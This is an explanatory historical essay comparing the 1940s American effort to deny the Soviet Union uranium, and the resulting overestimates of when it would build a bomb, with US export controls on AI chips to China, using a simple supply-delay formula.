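# Denying a rival uranium or AI chips, and overestimating the delay

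## Uranium, AI chips and the estimate of a rival's delay

A denied input is a material, component or machine that one state tries to keep from another. In the 1940s the United States treated uranium as one. Many American officials and analysts expected a uranium shortage to keep the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb for years, but it tested one in August 1949. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. Some observers expected this to leave Chinese AI far behind, but Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the leading American ones, even though China has much less total computing power.

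The expected delay from denying a rival either uranium or AI chips is calculated from how much of the input the rival needs, how much it already has, and how fast it can get more. The calculation is easy, but the numbers are hard to determine and depend on what a reactor does with uranium and what an AI developer does with chips.

### From ore to a bomb core

Uranium is fairly common in the earth's crust, at about 4 parts per million, but rock worth mining for it is much rarer. An ore's grade is the share of uranium oxide in the rock, and it can vary widely within a single mine. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports grades from 0.14 to 4.52 per cent at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Mills turn ore into a concentrate, uranium oxide (U3O8), which is about 85 per cent uranium by weight. Governments usually counted their stocks in this form. Factories then purify the oxide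 and reduce it to metal.

Making a hundred tons of uranium metal takes about 118 tons of oxide, if none is wasted. Getting that much oxide from Tiuia-Muiun would take about 2,600 tons of the richest ore or 84,000 tons of the poorest. Miners took only 5,000 tons of ore from the site between 1923 and 1936. So whether a country "has" uranium depends partly on how poor an ore it is willing to mine, and a government in a hurry may mine ore that no company would.

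The physics of fission explains why anyone would need a hundred tons, and the American government published much of it in 1945 in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the physicist Henry Smyth. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. When a slow neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually undergoes fission, which means it splits and releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei. Smyth's second chapter, *Statement Of The Problem*, describes four processes that compete for each neutron. The neutron may cause a fission, escape from the pile, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, or be absorbed by an impurity. A chain reaction runs only if fission releases enough neutrons to make up for all these losses.

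Much of this depends on the neutrons' speed. Fission releases fast neutrons, and uranium-238 is most likely to absorb them at intermediate speeds, as they slow to the speeds at which uranium-235 splits best. Reactor builders therefore set lumps of uranium in a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons by collision without absorbing many of them. In a typical graphite reactor, a neutron collides about 200 times between leaving one lump and entering the next, losing around a sixth of its energy each time, so it is usually slow when it reaches uranium again. Heavy water (water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope, deuterium) has clear advantages as a moderator, but in 1940 American laboratories had made only a few litres of it. American industry already produced many hundreds of tons of graphite a year, though not at the purity a reactor needs.

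The Smyth Report condenses the whole competition into one number, the multiplication factor k:

k = ε × p × f × η

Here ε is a small increase from fissions that fast neutrons cause, p is the chance that a neutron slows down without uranium-238 capturing it, f is the chance that uranium absorbs a slow neutron before the moderator or some other material does, and η is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron that uranium absorbs. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Natural uranium can only just bring k above 1. Commercial oxide with 2 to 5 per cent of impurities gave the Chicago physicists a k of about 0.87, and a cleaner grade gave 0.98. They did not measure a value above 1 until July 1942, when oxide that a St. Louis chemical works had purified with ether gave 1.007. Many impurities had to be kept to a few parts per million in both the graphite and the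 uranium.

A reactor with so small a surplus of neutrons has to be big. It loses neutrons through its surface but makes them throughout its volume, so a larger pile loses a smaller share. According to Emelyanov's *Notes on the History of the First Atomic Reactor in the USSR*, Soviet physicists calculated that they would need 25 to 50 tons of uranium metal and several hundred tons of graphite. Chernyshev's *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (2025) reports that F-1, the reactor they started in December 1946, held 34.8 tons of metal, 12.9 tons of uranium dioxide and 420 tons of graphite. The first American pile, four years earlier, held only about 6 tons of metal because no more was available, and Enrico Fermi's group filled the rest of the lattice with oxide. The shortage delayed the group by months, but their pile shows that a reactor did not strictly need tens of tons of metal.

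F-1 and the Chicago pile proved that a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself. Making plutonium in quantity requires a production reactor, which works on the same principle at far higher power. Some of the spare neutrons enter uranium-238 and turn it into uranium-239. Half of that decays within 23 minutes to neptunium-239, and half of the neptunium decays within 2.3 days to plutonium-239, which splits about as readily as uranium-235 and can be used as a bomb's explosive. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and separate them, which is much easier than separating uranium-235 from the chemically identical uranium-238.

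How fast a reactor produces plutonium depends on its power. Smyth estimated that producing a kilogram a day would require a reactor to release between 500,000 and 1,500,000 kilowatts. At 200 watts, the Chicago pile's early peak, a kilogram would have taken at least about 7,000 years. The first full-scale production reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, was therefore a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 tubes of natural uranium running through it, cooled by water from the Columbia River (US Department of Energy, 2020). The first Soviet production reactor, which Chernyshev calls reactor "A", used 150 tons of uranium and over 1,000 tons of graphite and ran at 100,000 kilowatts.

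The plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb weighed 6.19 kilograms, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024). By Smyth's rule, a reactor the size of "A" makes that much in one to three months at full power, not counting losses in the chemical processing. The reactor needs tons of uranium to keep the reaction going, but very little of it turns into anything else. Even at Hanford, only a few grams in every million changed in a day. A first bomb therefore needs only kilograms of plutonium, but a state cannot make them this way until it has enough uranium to fill a reactor.

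A bomb could also be made from uranium-235 separated from natural uranium. In 1940 physicists commonly guessed that this would take between 1 and 100 kilograms of the pure isotope. Uranium-235 makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium, so even perfect separation would require between 140 kilograms and 14 tons of raw material. Real plants need more because they leave much of the isotope behind. This route may still use less uranium than a reactor, but the difficulty shifts to the separation plant. Any estimate of how much uranium a bomb requires therefore has to specify the route.

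### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and use "compute" to mean computing power in general. Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022, can do about 989 trillion FLOP per second. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, gives figures of 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's B200 and about 750 trillion for the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese firm Huawei.

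A chip's raw speed is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the supply of data by stacking memory chips beside the processor and linking them to it with many short connections. Nvidia's B200 can move 8 terabytes a second between its memory and its processor, while Huawei's 910C can move 3.2. Links between chips also matter, because a large model does not fit on one chip and thousands of chips have to exchange results as they work. Software is a further obstacle for Huawei. By 2025 Nvidia had been refining its programming tools for more than fifteen years, whereas developers complained that Huawei's were unstable and poorly documented.

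A factory makes the processor by using light to print circuits on a silicon wafer, a process called lithography. Advanced chips are printed with either deep ultraviolet light (DUV), the older method, or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength draws finer lines in a single pass. A factory with only DUV machines can partly make up the difference by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of a flaw. One Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all advanced lithography machines, and China cannot buy its EUV machines. A stage of production with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint, because a state can hope to stop or slow a rival by blocking access to it.

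A chipmaker with worse equipment may still produce chips, but it often gets fewer good ones per wafer. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that less than half of the chips China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, printed at one advanced generation worked, against about 90 per cent at its Taiwanese competitor, TSMC. At those rates, SMIC needs nearly twice as many wafers, or more, for the same output, though a subsidy can cover the extra cost for a while.

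Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In training, they run a model over huge amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model for users, who ask it questions or have it write code. Once a developer has settled on the model and the data, a training run takes a fixed amount of computation and then ends. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take roughly 200 days if nothing else slowed it down.

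A country's demand has no such limit. Every additional user adds to the demand for inference, and dozens of companies want to train models and run experiments at once. Estimates in Blablová and Rahman put legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China in 2024 at roughly one million, with another 200,000 of one Huawei model. Most of the Nvidia chips were reduced-performance versions designed to comply with the export limits, so they cannot be counted one for one as H100s. Even so, 10,000 chips is one per cent of a million, and a supply far too small for everything a national industry would like to do may be ample for one good run if a single developer can get enough of it. Chinese chips went to several developers in small lots, and many had defects, which is partly why Blablová and Rahman thought the domestic supply was insufficient for frontier training.

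Training a model requires better chips than running a finished one. Blablová and Rahman found many Chinese teams running finished models on Huawei's processors and saving their Nvidia chips for training. A weaker substitute can therefore be valuable even if nobody trains a leading model on it, because it frees the scarce better chips for training.

### The arithmetic of delay

Let R be the amount of the denied input that a rival requires for some result, S the stock it already has, and F its inflow each year. If R is greater than S, the input delays the rival by about

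(R − S) / F years.

A hypothetical country needs 200 tons of uranium for its first production reactor, has 20, and obtains 20 more each year, so it will wait nine years. The table shows how that wait changes when one or two of the figures are wrong.

| Case | R (tons) | S (tons) | F (tons a year) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 200 | 20 | 20 | 9 years |
| Half the requirement | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 years |
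| A further 100 tons in stock | 200 | 120 | 20 | 4 years |
| Both at once | 100 | 120 | 20 | none |
| Twice the inflow | 200 | 20 | 40 | 4½ years |

Two mistakes, neither of them absurd, remove the whole delay, because each ton of error in R or S shifts the estimate by 1/F years. At 20 tons a year, that is about 18 days per ton. The tighter the embargo, the more the estimate depends on getting the requirement and the stock right. If only 5 tons a year get through, the estimate rises to 36 years, but each ton of error shifts it by 73 days, and a forgotten warehouse holding 100 tons takes 20 years off.

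The analyst can get all three terms wrong. R may be too high if he based it on his own country's plant and the rival finds a leaner design or a different route to the same end. S depends on intelligence, which may miss stock that the rival bought early or captured from somebody else. F may include sources he overlooked, such as poor ore, smuggled goods, legal imports of a lower grade, or new production at home. He can also predict too short a delay by counting ore in the ground as metal, or chips in a warehouse as a working cluster.

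The denial itself also tends to change F. If the invented country responds by opening mines, and its inflow rises from 20 tons in the first year to 40 in the second, 60 in the third and 80 in the fourth, it has its missing 180 tons after three years and nine months. The first estimate was more than five years too long, even though it used the correct inflow for the first year.

The formula gives the date of a rival's bomb only when the denied input is the slowest part of the project. A bomb also requires a chemical plant and a working design, and an AI model requires engineers, data and electricity. If the rest of the work on a bomb takes five years and goes on at the same time, cutting the uranium delay from four years to zero doesn't make the bomb arrive any sooner.

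Finally, R has to refer to a definite result, such as one reactor load or one training run of known size. If the result is "keeping up with the United States", R rises every year, and if it rises faster than the rival's inflow, the gap never closes, however many particular results the rival matches. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage in computing power for at least the rest of the decade, but they expected Chinese developers to still be able to train frontier models, at much greater expense. Similarly, at the end of 1949, a few months after its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium by Chernyshev's figures, enough for about three cores of the Nagasaki size, while American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms.

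## 1943 to 1945: buying up the world's uranium

Before the Second World War, uranium was a minor commodity. Potters and glassmakers used about 140 metric tons of uranium oxide a year as a colouring, and companies mined the ore mostly for its radium. The richest known mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. Some of its ore was 65 per cent oxide or more, while miners elsewhere considered 0.03 per cent good. By 1937 the mine's owner, Union Minière du Haut Katanga, had stockpiled enough ore to meet thirty years of demand, so it stopped mining.

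In 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, feared that Germany would take the Congo, so he had about 1,140 metric tons of ore shipped to a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. He suggested to American officials that they might want it, but they took no notice. According to the National Park Service, this changed in the autumn of 1942, when Sengier applied for a licence to send some of the ore to Canada. Kenneth Nichols, second in command of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, heard about this and quickly bought the Staten Island ore and the stockpiles still in Africa. Union Minière eventually supplied about two thirds of the project's uranium.

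The project also bought uranium in the United States. Chenoweth puts its purchases from mills on the Colorado Plateau at 2,698,000 pounds of oxide, or about 1,220 metric tons. The mills extracted vanadium, a metal used in steel, and most of the uranium came from reprocessing their waste. By the end of 1946 the project had acquired about 9,100 metric tons of oxide from all sources, six times its 1942 target.

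### The survey

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted to know how much uranium other countries could get, so he set up a secret office in New York, code-named the Murray Hill Area, to find out. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. Groves sent geologists abroad, and a contractor, the Union Mines Development Corporation, carried out geological investigations.

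A survey based on published geology mostly finds uranium where somebody has already looked for it and written about it, and few people had. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that geologists had prospected poorly for uranium because it had so few uses, so most people thought it was rare. The Congo's rich ore and Union Minière's huge stock gave mining companies even less reason to search elsewhere. A blank on the Murray Hill maps could mean that a region had no uranium, or only that no geologist had looked for it there. Groves could send people to check in Portugal or Brazil, but not in the Soviet Union, where the United States had no agents.

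### The Combined Development Trust

On 13 June 1944 the United States and Britain agreed to set up the Combined Development Trust to buy and control uranium and thorium abroad. (A reactor can turn thorium into uranium-233, which also undergoes fission.) Groves became its chairman, and the two governments split the cost equally. To keep the spending secret from Congress, Groves held the American money in a special account outside the usual audits. By 1947 he had deposited $37.5 million.

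The Trust's most important deal was for the Congo's ore. Paul-Henri Spaak (1944), the Belgian foreign minister, set out the terms that September in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*. The Trust would buy ore and concentrates containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would help the company get the equipment to reopen the mine. The two governments would also have first refusal on all uranium and thorium ore from the Congo until the company fulfilled the contract and for ten years afterward. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but it needed American and British agreement to use the ore as a source of energy. The contracted oxide contained about 1,320 metric tons of uranium, almost nine times what the first Soviet production reactor would use.

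By the end of 1945 the Trust was at work in several other countries. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records Groves's progress report to the committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw atomic cooperation. In Portugal the Trust was trying to get complete control of the uranium deposits, which Groves thought were large enough to let another country do "extensive experimental work". In Travancore, a princely state in southern India, British negotiators had secured control over exports of monazite, a sand that contains thorium, and mining there had stopped. Brazil had signed an agreement on its monazite in July. The Congo's seller had obtained two more contracts and wanted a clause tying the price to gold. American law didn't allow one, so the United States agreed to pay 15 per cent extra on its share.

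Groves also told the committee that the Trust wanted to extract high-grade ore "at the earliest possible moment", and he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. When he asked the members to restate their policy, they agreed that the Trust should try to secure exclusive control of raw materials wherever they were.

The buyers worried about running short themselves. In July 1945 the committee allocated all the Trust's uranium to the United States while the war lasted, which left Britain without a reserve. Early the next year the British members asked for half of the new supplies to go to Britain and Canada. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, they warned that raw materials "may well become in short supply" as the three national programmes grew. They may have been right about their own needs, but the Soviet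 Union at first needed only enough uranium to fill one reactor.

### The letter of 3 December 1945

Groves summed up the survey in a secret letter to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War and chairman of the Combined Policy Committee (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). The first of the letter's ten points is that the "Trust group of nations", meaning the countries in the Trust and those whose supplies it controlled, had 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it.

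Groves's 97 per cent covered only the output of working mines. His second and third points dealt with deposits that nobody was mining yet, and the Trust's share of those was much smaller. Writers have often overstated what the figure covers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives it as 97 per cent of the world's uranium ore, and Gordin as 97 per cent of the world's known uranium.

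| What Groves counted | Trust group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3%, countries not named |
| Large deposits of lower grade, ready for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more, ignoring cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

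In the last row, the Trust had only about a third, and the Soviet Union and one other country had the rest. Groves wrote in his fourth point that Russia and possibly Sweden were the only countries outside the Trust group that might challenge it soon. He called Russian resources "far inferior" and said the Russians probably could not use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". At the meeting that received the letter, someone added that developing the Soviet and Argentine deposits would take "a revolution in extraction technique", and Groves said there was no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union.

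His fifth point was about places geologists had not explored. He thought new discoveries were "not improbable" in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa (now Angola), but he didn't expect them to matter, because those places lacked the industry to build a bomb. He didn't apply the same reasoning to the unexplored parts of the Soviet Union, which had far more industry.

In his sixth point, Groves put the Trust group's share of the world's thorium at about 65 per cent. In the seventh, he stated an assumption underlying the others, that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. In the eighth, he admitted there was "no possibility" of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium, either commercially or politically. He ended by calling his figures "rough approximations" and asking the committee to keep them secret even from Americans.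 He feared some Americans "might be tempted to profit by the information", but the secrecy also kept the figures from most of the geologists who could have questioned them.

Groves didn't mention Czechoslovakia or Germany. Jáchymov, in Czechoslovakia, was one of the best-known uranium mines in the world. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* describes it as the only known source that the western Allies had failed to secure during the war. The Red Army occupied Jáchymov in August 1945. On 23 November, ten days before Groves signed his letter, Czechoslovakia agreed in a secret treaty to sell its uranium only to the Soviet Union. Groves may have included Jáchymov in the unnamed 3 per cent, but he can't have included the richer deposits across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet zone of Germany, because in August 1945 nobody yet knew how rich they were.

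### A share of output and a rival's needs

An analyst has to know the total supply in tons to work out whether the 3 per cent outside the 97 per cent figure was enough for a reactor. Suppose the 9,100 tons of oxide the Manhattan Project had acquired by the end of 1946 were 97 per cent of all the oxide available. The other 3 per cent would be about 280 tons, containing roughly 240 tons of uranium. Groves's minimum stock was 100 tons, and the first Soviet production reactor used 150. The Soviet Union would not have got every ton left over, but in this example it could have filled that reactor with only part of the remainder.

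Groves's hundred tons was a reasonable figure. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), an account of the American plutonium project, gives the requirement for even a laboratory-scale pile as about 45 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. A production reactor needs more, but far less than the thousands of tons the United States was collecting. Even a modest deposit outside the Trust's control could therefore be enough, and Groves had already conceded that some deposits would stay outside it. That may be why the Trust took so much trouble over Portugal.

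Uranium output in 1945 was also a poor guide to what the Soviet Union could produce later. Most of the mines working then could compete in a small peacetime market, so their output showed where uranium was cheap to produce. Groves's percentages didn't measure the Soviet stock or its yearly inflow, and he included no estimate of how fast the Soviet Union could open new mines.

His main argument against Soviet ore was therefore its cost, but ore is a small part of the cost of a bomb programme. The Manhattan Project had spent about $27.6 million on raw materials by the end of 1946, out of about $2 billion in total. At ten times the price per ton, the ore would have cost $276 million, about a seventh of what the project spent. A government that wanted a bomb badly enough could pay that, and the Americans themselves had been reprocessing mill waste in Colorado. A geological survey couldn't show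 whether Stalin would pay it. Even with the money, extracting uranium from very poor ore would have taken labour, chemicals and time.

### Up to twenty years

Gordin has collected three of Groves's estimates, all from the autumn of 1945, of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. At a War Department meeting on 28 September, Groves allowed three years for the science, provided the Soviet Union had efficient administration and help from German scientists. He said the industrial problems would take five years with a major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. On 9 October he told a committee of the House of Representatives that another powerful country starting without "particular ideas" would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" its efforts were. On 29 November, four days before he signed the letter on uranium, he told a Senate committee that if the Soviets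 worked in complete secrecy they would probably succeed "within 15 to 20 years — more likely the latter".

The twenty-year figure was therefore conditional. The Soviet Union tested its bomb just under four years after Groves's statement to the House, so even the low end of his range was about a year too long. The high end, which he had moved to by November, was much further off.

Groves based the estimate mainly on Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this to conversations Groves had with American manufacturers before the first bomb test. On 21 May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the Hanford reactors. Read remembered an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow, where the workers "were so poor that they allowed machinery to pound itself to death". He said the Soviets would not live long enough to build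 a plant like Hanford, even with the blueprints.

On 1 June four more executives spoke to the Interim Committee, a group that advised the American government on atomic policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said the company had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other firms to finish Hanford on time. He thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, assuming it already had the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman, which ran a plant separating uranium-235 with electromagnets, doubted that Soviet factories could make precise enough equipment for one. George Bucher of Westinghouse said that with captured German scientists and technicians, the Soviets might have an electromagnetic pilot plant in nine months, though full operation would take at least three years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide spoke about gaseous diffusion, which separates the isotopes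 by passing a uranium gas through millions of extremely fine barriers. He expected the Soviets to need at least ten years for this without American knowledge, including five to develop the barrier.

Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident of his estimate with each speaker. But the speakers' figures didn't really support twenty years. Carpenter, Bucher and Rafferty were describing different ways to make bomb material, and the Soviet Union needed only one of them to work. If Carpenter was right about reactors, Rafferty's ten years for a diffusion plant would not have delayed a plutonium bomb. Carpenter and Bucher gave their figures as minimums, and a plant is only part of a bomb project, but a careful listener could have left the meeting expecting something nearer five years than twenty. Carpenter's assumption that the Soviets had the plans was more plausible than it sounded. Soviet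 spies had obtained a good deal of information from the Manhattan Project, and Gordin finds no sign that Groves allowed for this, although he knew more about the spying than any other forecaster.

Groves made the same industrial argument publicly in the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948. According to Houghton's summary, Groves thought the Soviet Union would have needed more than ten years even if the United States had sent it every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. One diffusion plant had required 12,000 construction drawings, and the blueprints for the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee would weigh over 230 tons. He wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to the American achievement.

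It is harder to tell how much uranium contributed to Groves's estimate. He could not discuss the Trust in public, so his not mentioning it in testimony is only weak evidence that it didn't influence him. Gordin suggests that the best-informed officials tended to give the longest estimates partly because they knew of the Trust's secret hold on uranium. But when Groves spoke behind closed doors at the War Department, the figures Gordin quotes covered science and industry, with no separate allowance for finding ore. Groves may have counted mining among the industrial problems. The Trust probably made him more confident in a long estimate, but he would likely have given one anyway.

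Gordin and Houghton explain the mistake differently. Houghton blames mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would have to do everything the way the Americans had. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, since the uranium shortage and the ruined economy did slow the Soviet project more than the physics did, but misjudged Stalin, who could force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. Gordin's explanation fits Groves's letter on uranium better, because Groves wrote in it that Soviet ore was usable if costs did not matter.

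### Shorter estimates

Other people close to the project expected a much shorter delay. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote to the Secretary of War in September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. They thought any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Bush nevertheless favoured controlling uranium. He sat on the Combined Policy Committee when it received Groves's letter, and he agreed that the Trust should keep seeking exclusive control.

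The most direct challenge to the uranium argument came in June 1945 from the Franck Report, written by a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck. The report mainly argues against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but it also concludes that the United States could not avoid an arms race by buying up the raw materials.

The committee agreed that countries in the western group held the largest known uranium deposits. But the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside that group, and the Soviet Union was known to be mining radium on its own territory. Radium forms in uranium ore, so a country that mines it has at least some uranium. The committee did not know how much the Soviet Union had found, so it reasoned from the country's size. By the committee's figures, the Soviet Union covered about a fifth of the earth's land, and its sphere of influence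 took in more. The committee wrote that the chance of so large an area having no large reserves of uranium was "too small to serve as a basis for security".

Franck's group had no better information about Soviet mines than Groves did. They reached a different conclusion because they asked how likely the Soviet Union was to find uranium once it looked, while Groves relied on what geologists had already reported. Their argument does have a gap. A large country probably has uranium somewhere, but its land area doesn't show whether finding the ore, building roads to it and starting a mine will take three years or fifteen.

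Elsewhere in the report, the committee wrote that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to catch up with the United States if it kept working hard.

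## 1945 to 1946: the expected length of the atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The atomic monopoly, the period in which only the United States had atomic bombs, began with the first test in July 1945. Within months American officials had to decide whether to share control of atomic energy with other countries, and on what terms. The urgency of an agreement depended on how long the Soviet Union would need to build its own bomb. With twenty years rather than three, the United States could hold out for the terms it wanted.

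In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September, Henry Stimson (1945) argued that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered far less than whether it was a willing partner when it did. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and soon, because he expected Soviet distrust to grow if the Americans negotiated while making a show of having the bomb.

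According to a Department of Energy history, Truman told Stimson he agreed, but on 3 October he named only Britain and Canada as partners for the first talks. In polls that September, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, lists the principles Truman announced on 27 October. One of them is that no nation can keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long, but Truman gave no date for when the monopoly would end.

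### Forecasts from two years to twenty

In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives if other countries helped it get and use specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not. The Chiefs' planners had consulted Groves, and the longer figure matches what he had told the Senate in November, so it is hardly an independent estimate. The Chiefs also wrote that all major powers had some access to the raw materials. By their figures, withholding equipment would delay a rival by ten years or more, but they gave no figure for withholding uranium.

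The table compares the Chiefs' forecast with others, including Bush and Conant's of September 1944, which comes from *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. It also shows the date each forecast implies for a Soviet bomb, counting from when the forecast was made. The actual date was 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | When | Time expected | Implied date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years at most | 1947 to 1948 | *The Manhattan Project* |
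| Stimson | 11 September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949 to 1965 | Stimson |
| Groves, at the War Department | 28 September 1945 | 8 years with a major effort, 10 to 13 at a peacetime pace | 1953, or 1955 to 1958 | Gordin |
| Groves, to the House | 9 October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 | Gordin |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | 18 October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 | Gordin |
| Truman | 27 October 1945 | Not long | No date | Wu |
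| Groves, to the Senate | 29 November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 | Gordin |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | 10 December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 | Gordin |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Early 1946 | 5 to 7 years with foreign equipment, 15 to 20 without | 1951 to 1953, or 1961 to 1966 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Vandenberg | 18 April 1946 | Probably no more than 5 years | By 1951 | Gordin |
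| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 | Gordin |
| Robert Oppenheimer, physicist | 14 April 1948 | "A long time to come" | No date | Gordin |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps more than 20 | 1952, or after 1970 | Gordin |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | About 4 years | 1952 | Gordin |

Groves's War Department figures assume that the industrial work would follow the three years of science.

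Most of these forecasts were too long, but Bush and Conant's forecast and Vandenberg's first one were too short by a year or two. Stimson's minimum was off by only thirteen days, but his range was too wide to plan around.

The forecasts are also hard to compare. As Gordin points out, few people said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Bush and Conant were predicting the end of a lead, which isn't quite the same as a test. Forecasters tended to repeat the same number as the years passed, so someone who said "five years" in 1945 might say it again in 1947 and 1949.

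### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal Report started with ore

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee that included Groves, Bush and Conant, with his deputy, Dean Acheson, as chairman. The committee took advice from five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was one of the five. Their plan came out in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

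The consultants did not trust inspectors to enforce a ban on bombs. The first steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same, so an inspector who found a plant would have to guess its owners' intentions. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous activities itself and own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever the uranium was for.

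Controlling uranium could work only if a bomb programme could not do without it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report calls uranium "indispensable" for making explosives or power on a large scale, and concedes that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Rich deposits were also much less common than oil fields. The report treats this scarcity as a danger as well as an opportunity, because countries competing for so few deposits might create "intolerable tensions". The premise about uranium still held in 1950, when a review in the State Department's files found no discovery that would allow large-scale atomic energy from anything but uranium or thorium, although other technical assumptions behind the plan had changed a great deal.

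Groves's Combined Development Trust relied on the same geology, but it could only buy ore from owners willing to sell. The Authority would have had the right to survey Soviet territory and keep surveying it as prospectors learned more. It would also have studied how to extract uranium from very poor sources, which Truman's October principles had already described as widely distributed. International ownership would therefore have dealt with the Trust's main weakness, which was that it could not find or close a mine inside the Soviet Union, but only if the Soviet Union let the Authority in.

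The consultants expected the American monopoly to be temporary, and they intended their plan to end it. Once the plan was in full operation, no country would legally own atomic weapons, stocks of bomb material, ore or the plants to process it. The transition would take years and require the United States to disclose some of what it knew. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that the early disclosures might shorten a rival's five years of work by as much as a year. Groves, who was on the committee, had told the Senate four months earlier that a rival would need at least fifteen years.

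### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. The consultants had relied on early warning and left other countries to decide how to respond to a violation. Baruch's biggest change was to call for penalties, set in the treaty, that no country could escape by using its veto. They would apply to particular offences, such as seizing the Authority's property or running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could each veto its decisions.

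Baruch also weakened the proposal on mines. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed giving the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium supplies, with the form of control depending on the deposit, which left room for control without ownership.

Two other features of Baruch's plan had earlier precedents. The first was control by separate stages, which the United States, Britain and Canada had called for in November 1945 and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had kept. The second was that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Bush and Groves, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, had assumed in November 1945 that the United States would go on making at least the explosive material for bombs during the negotiations.

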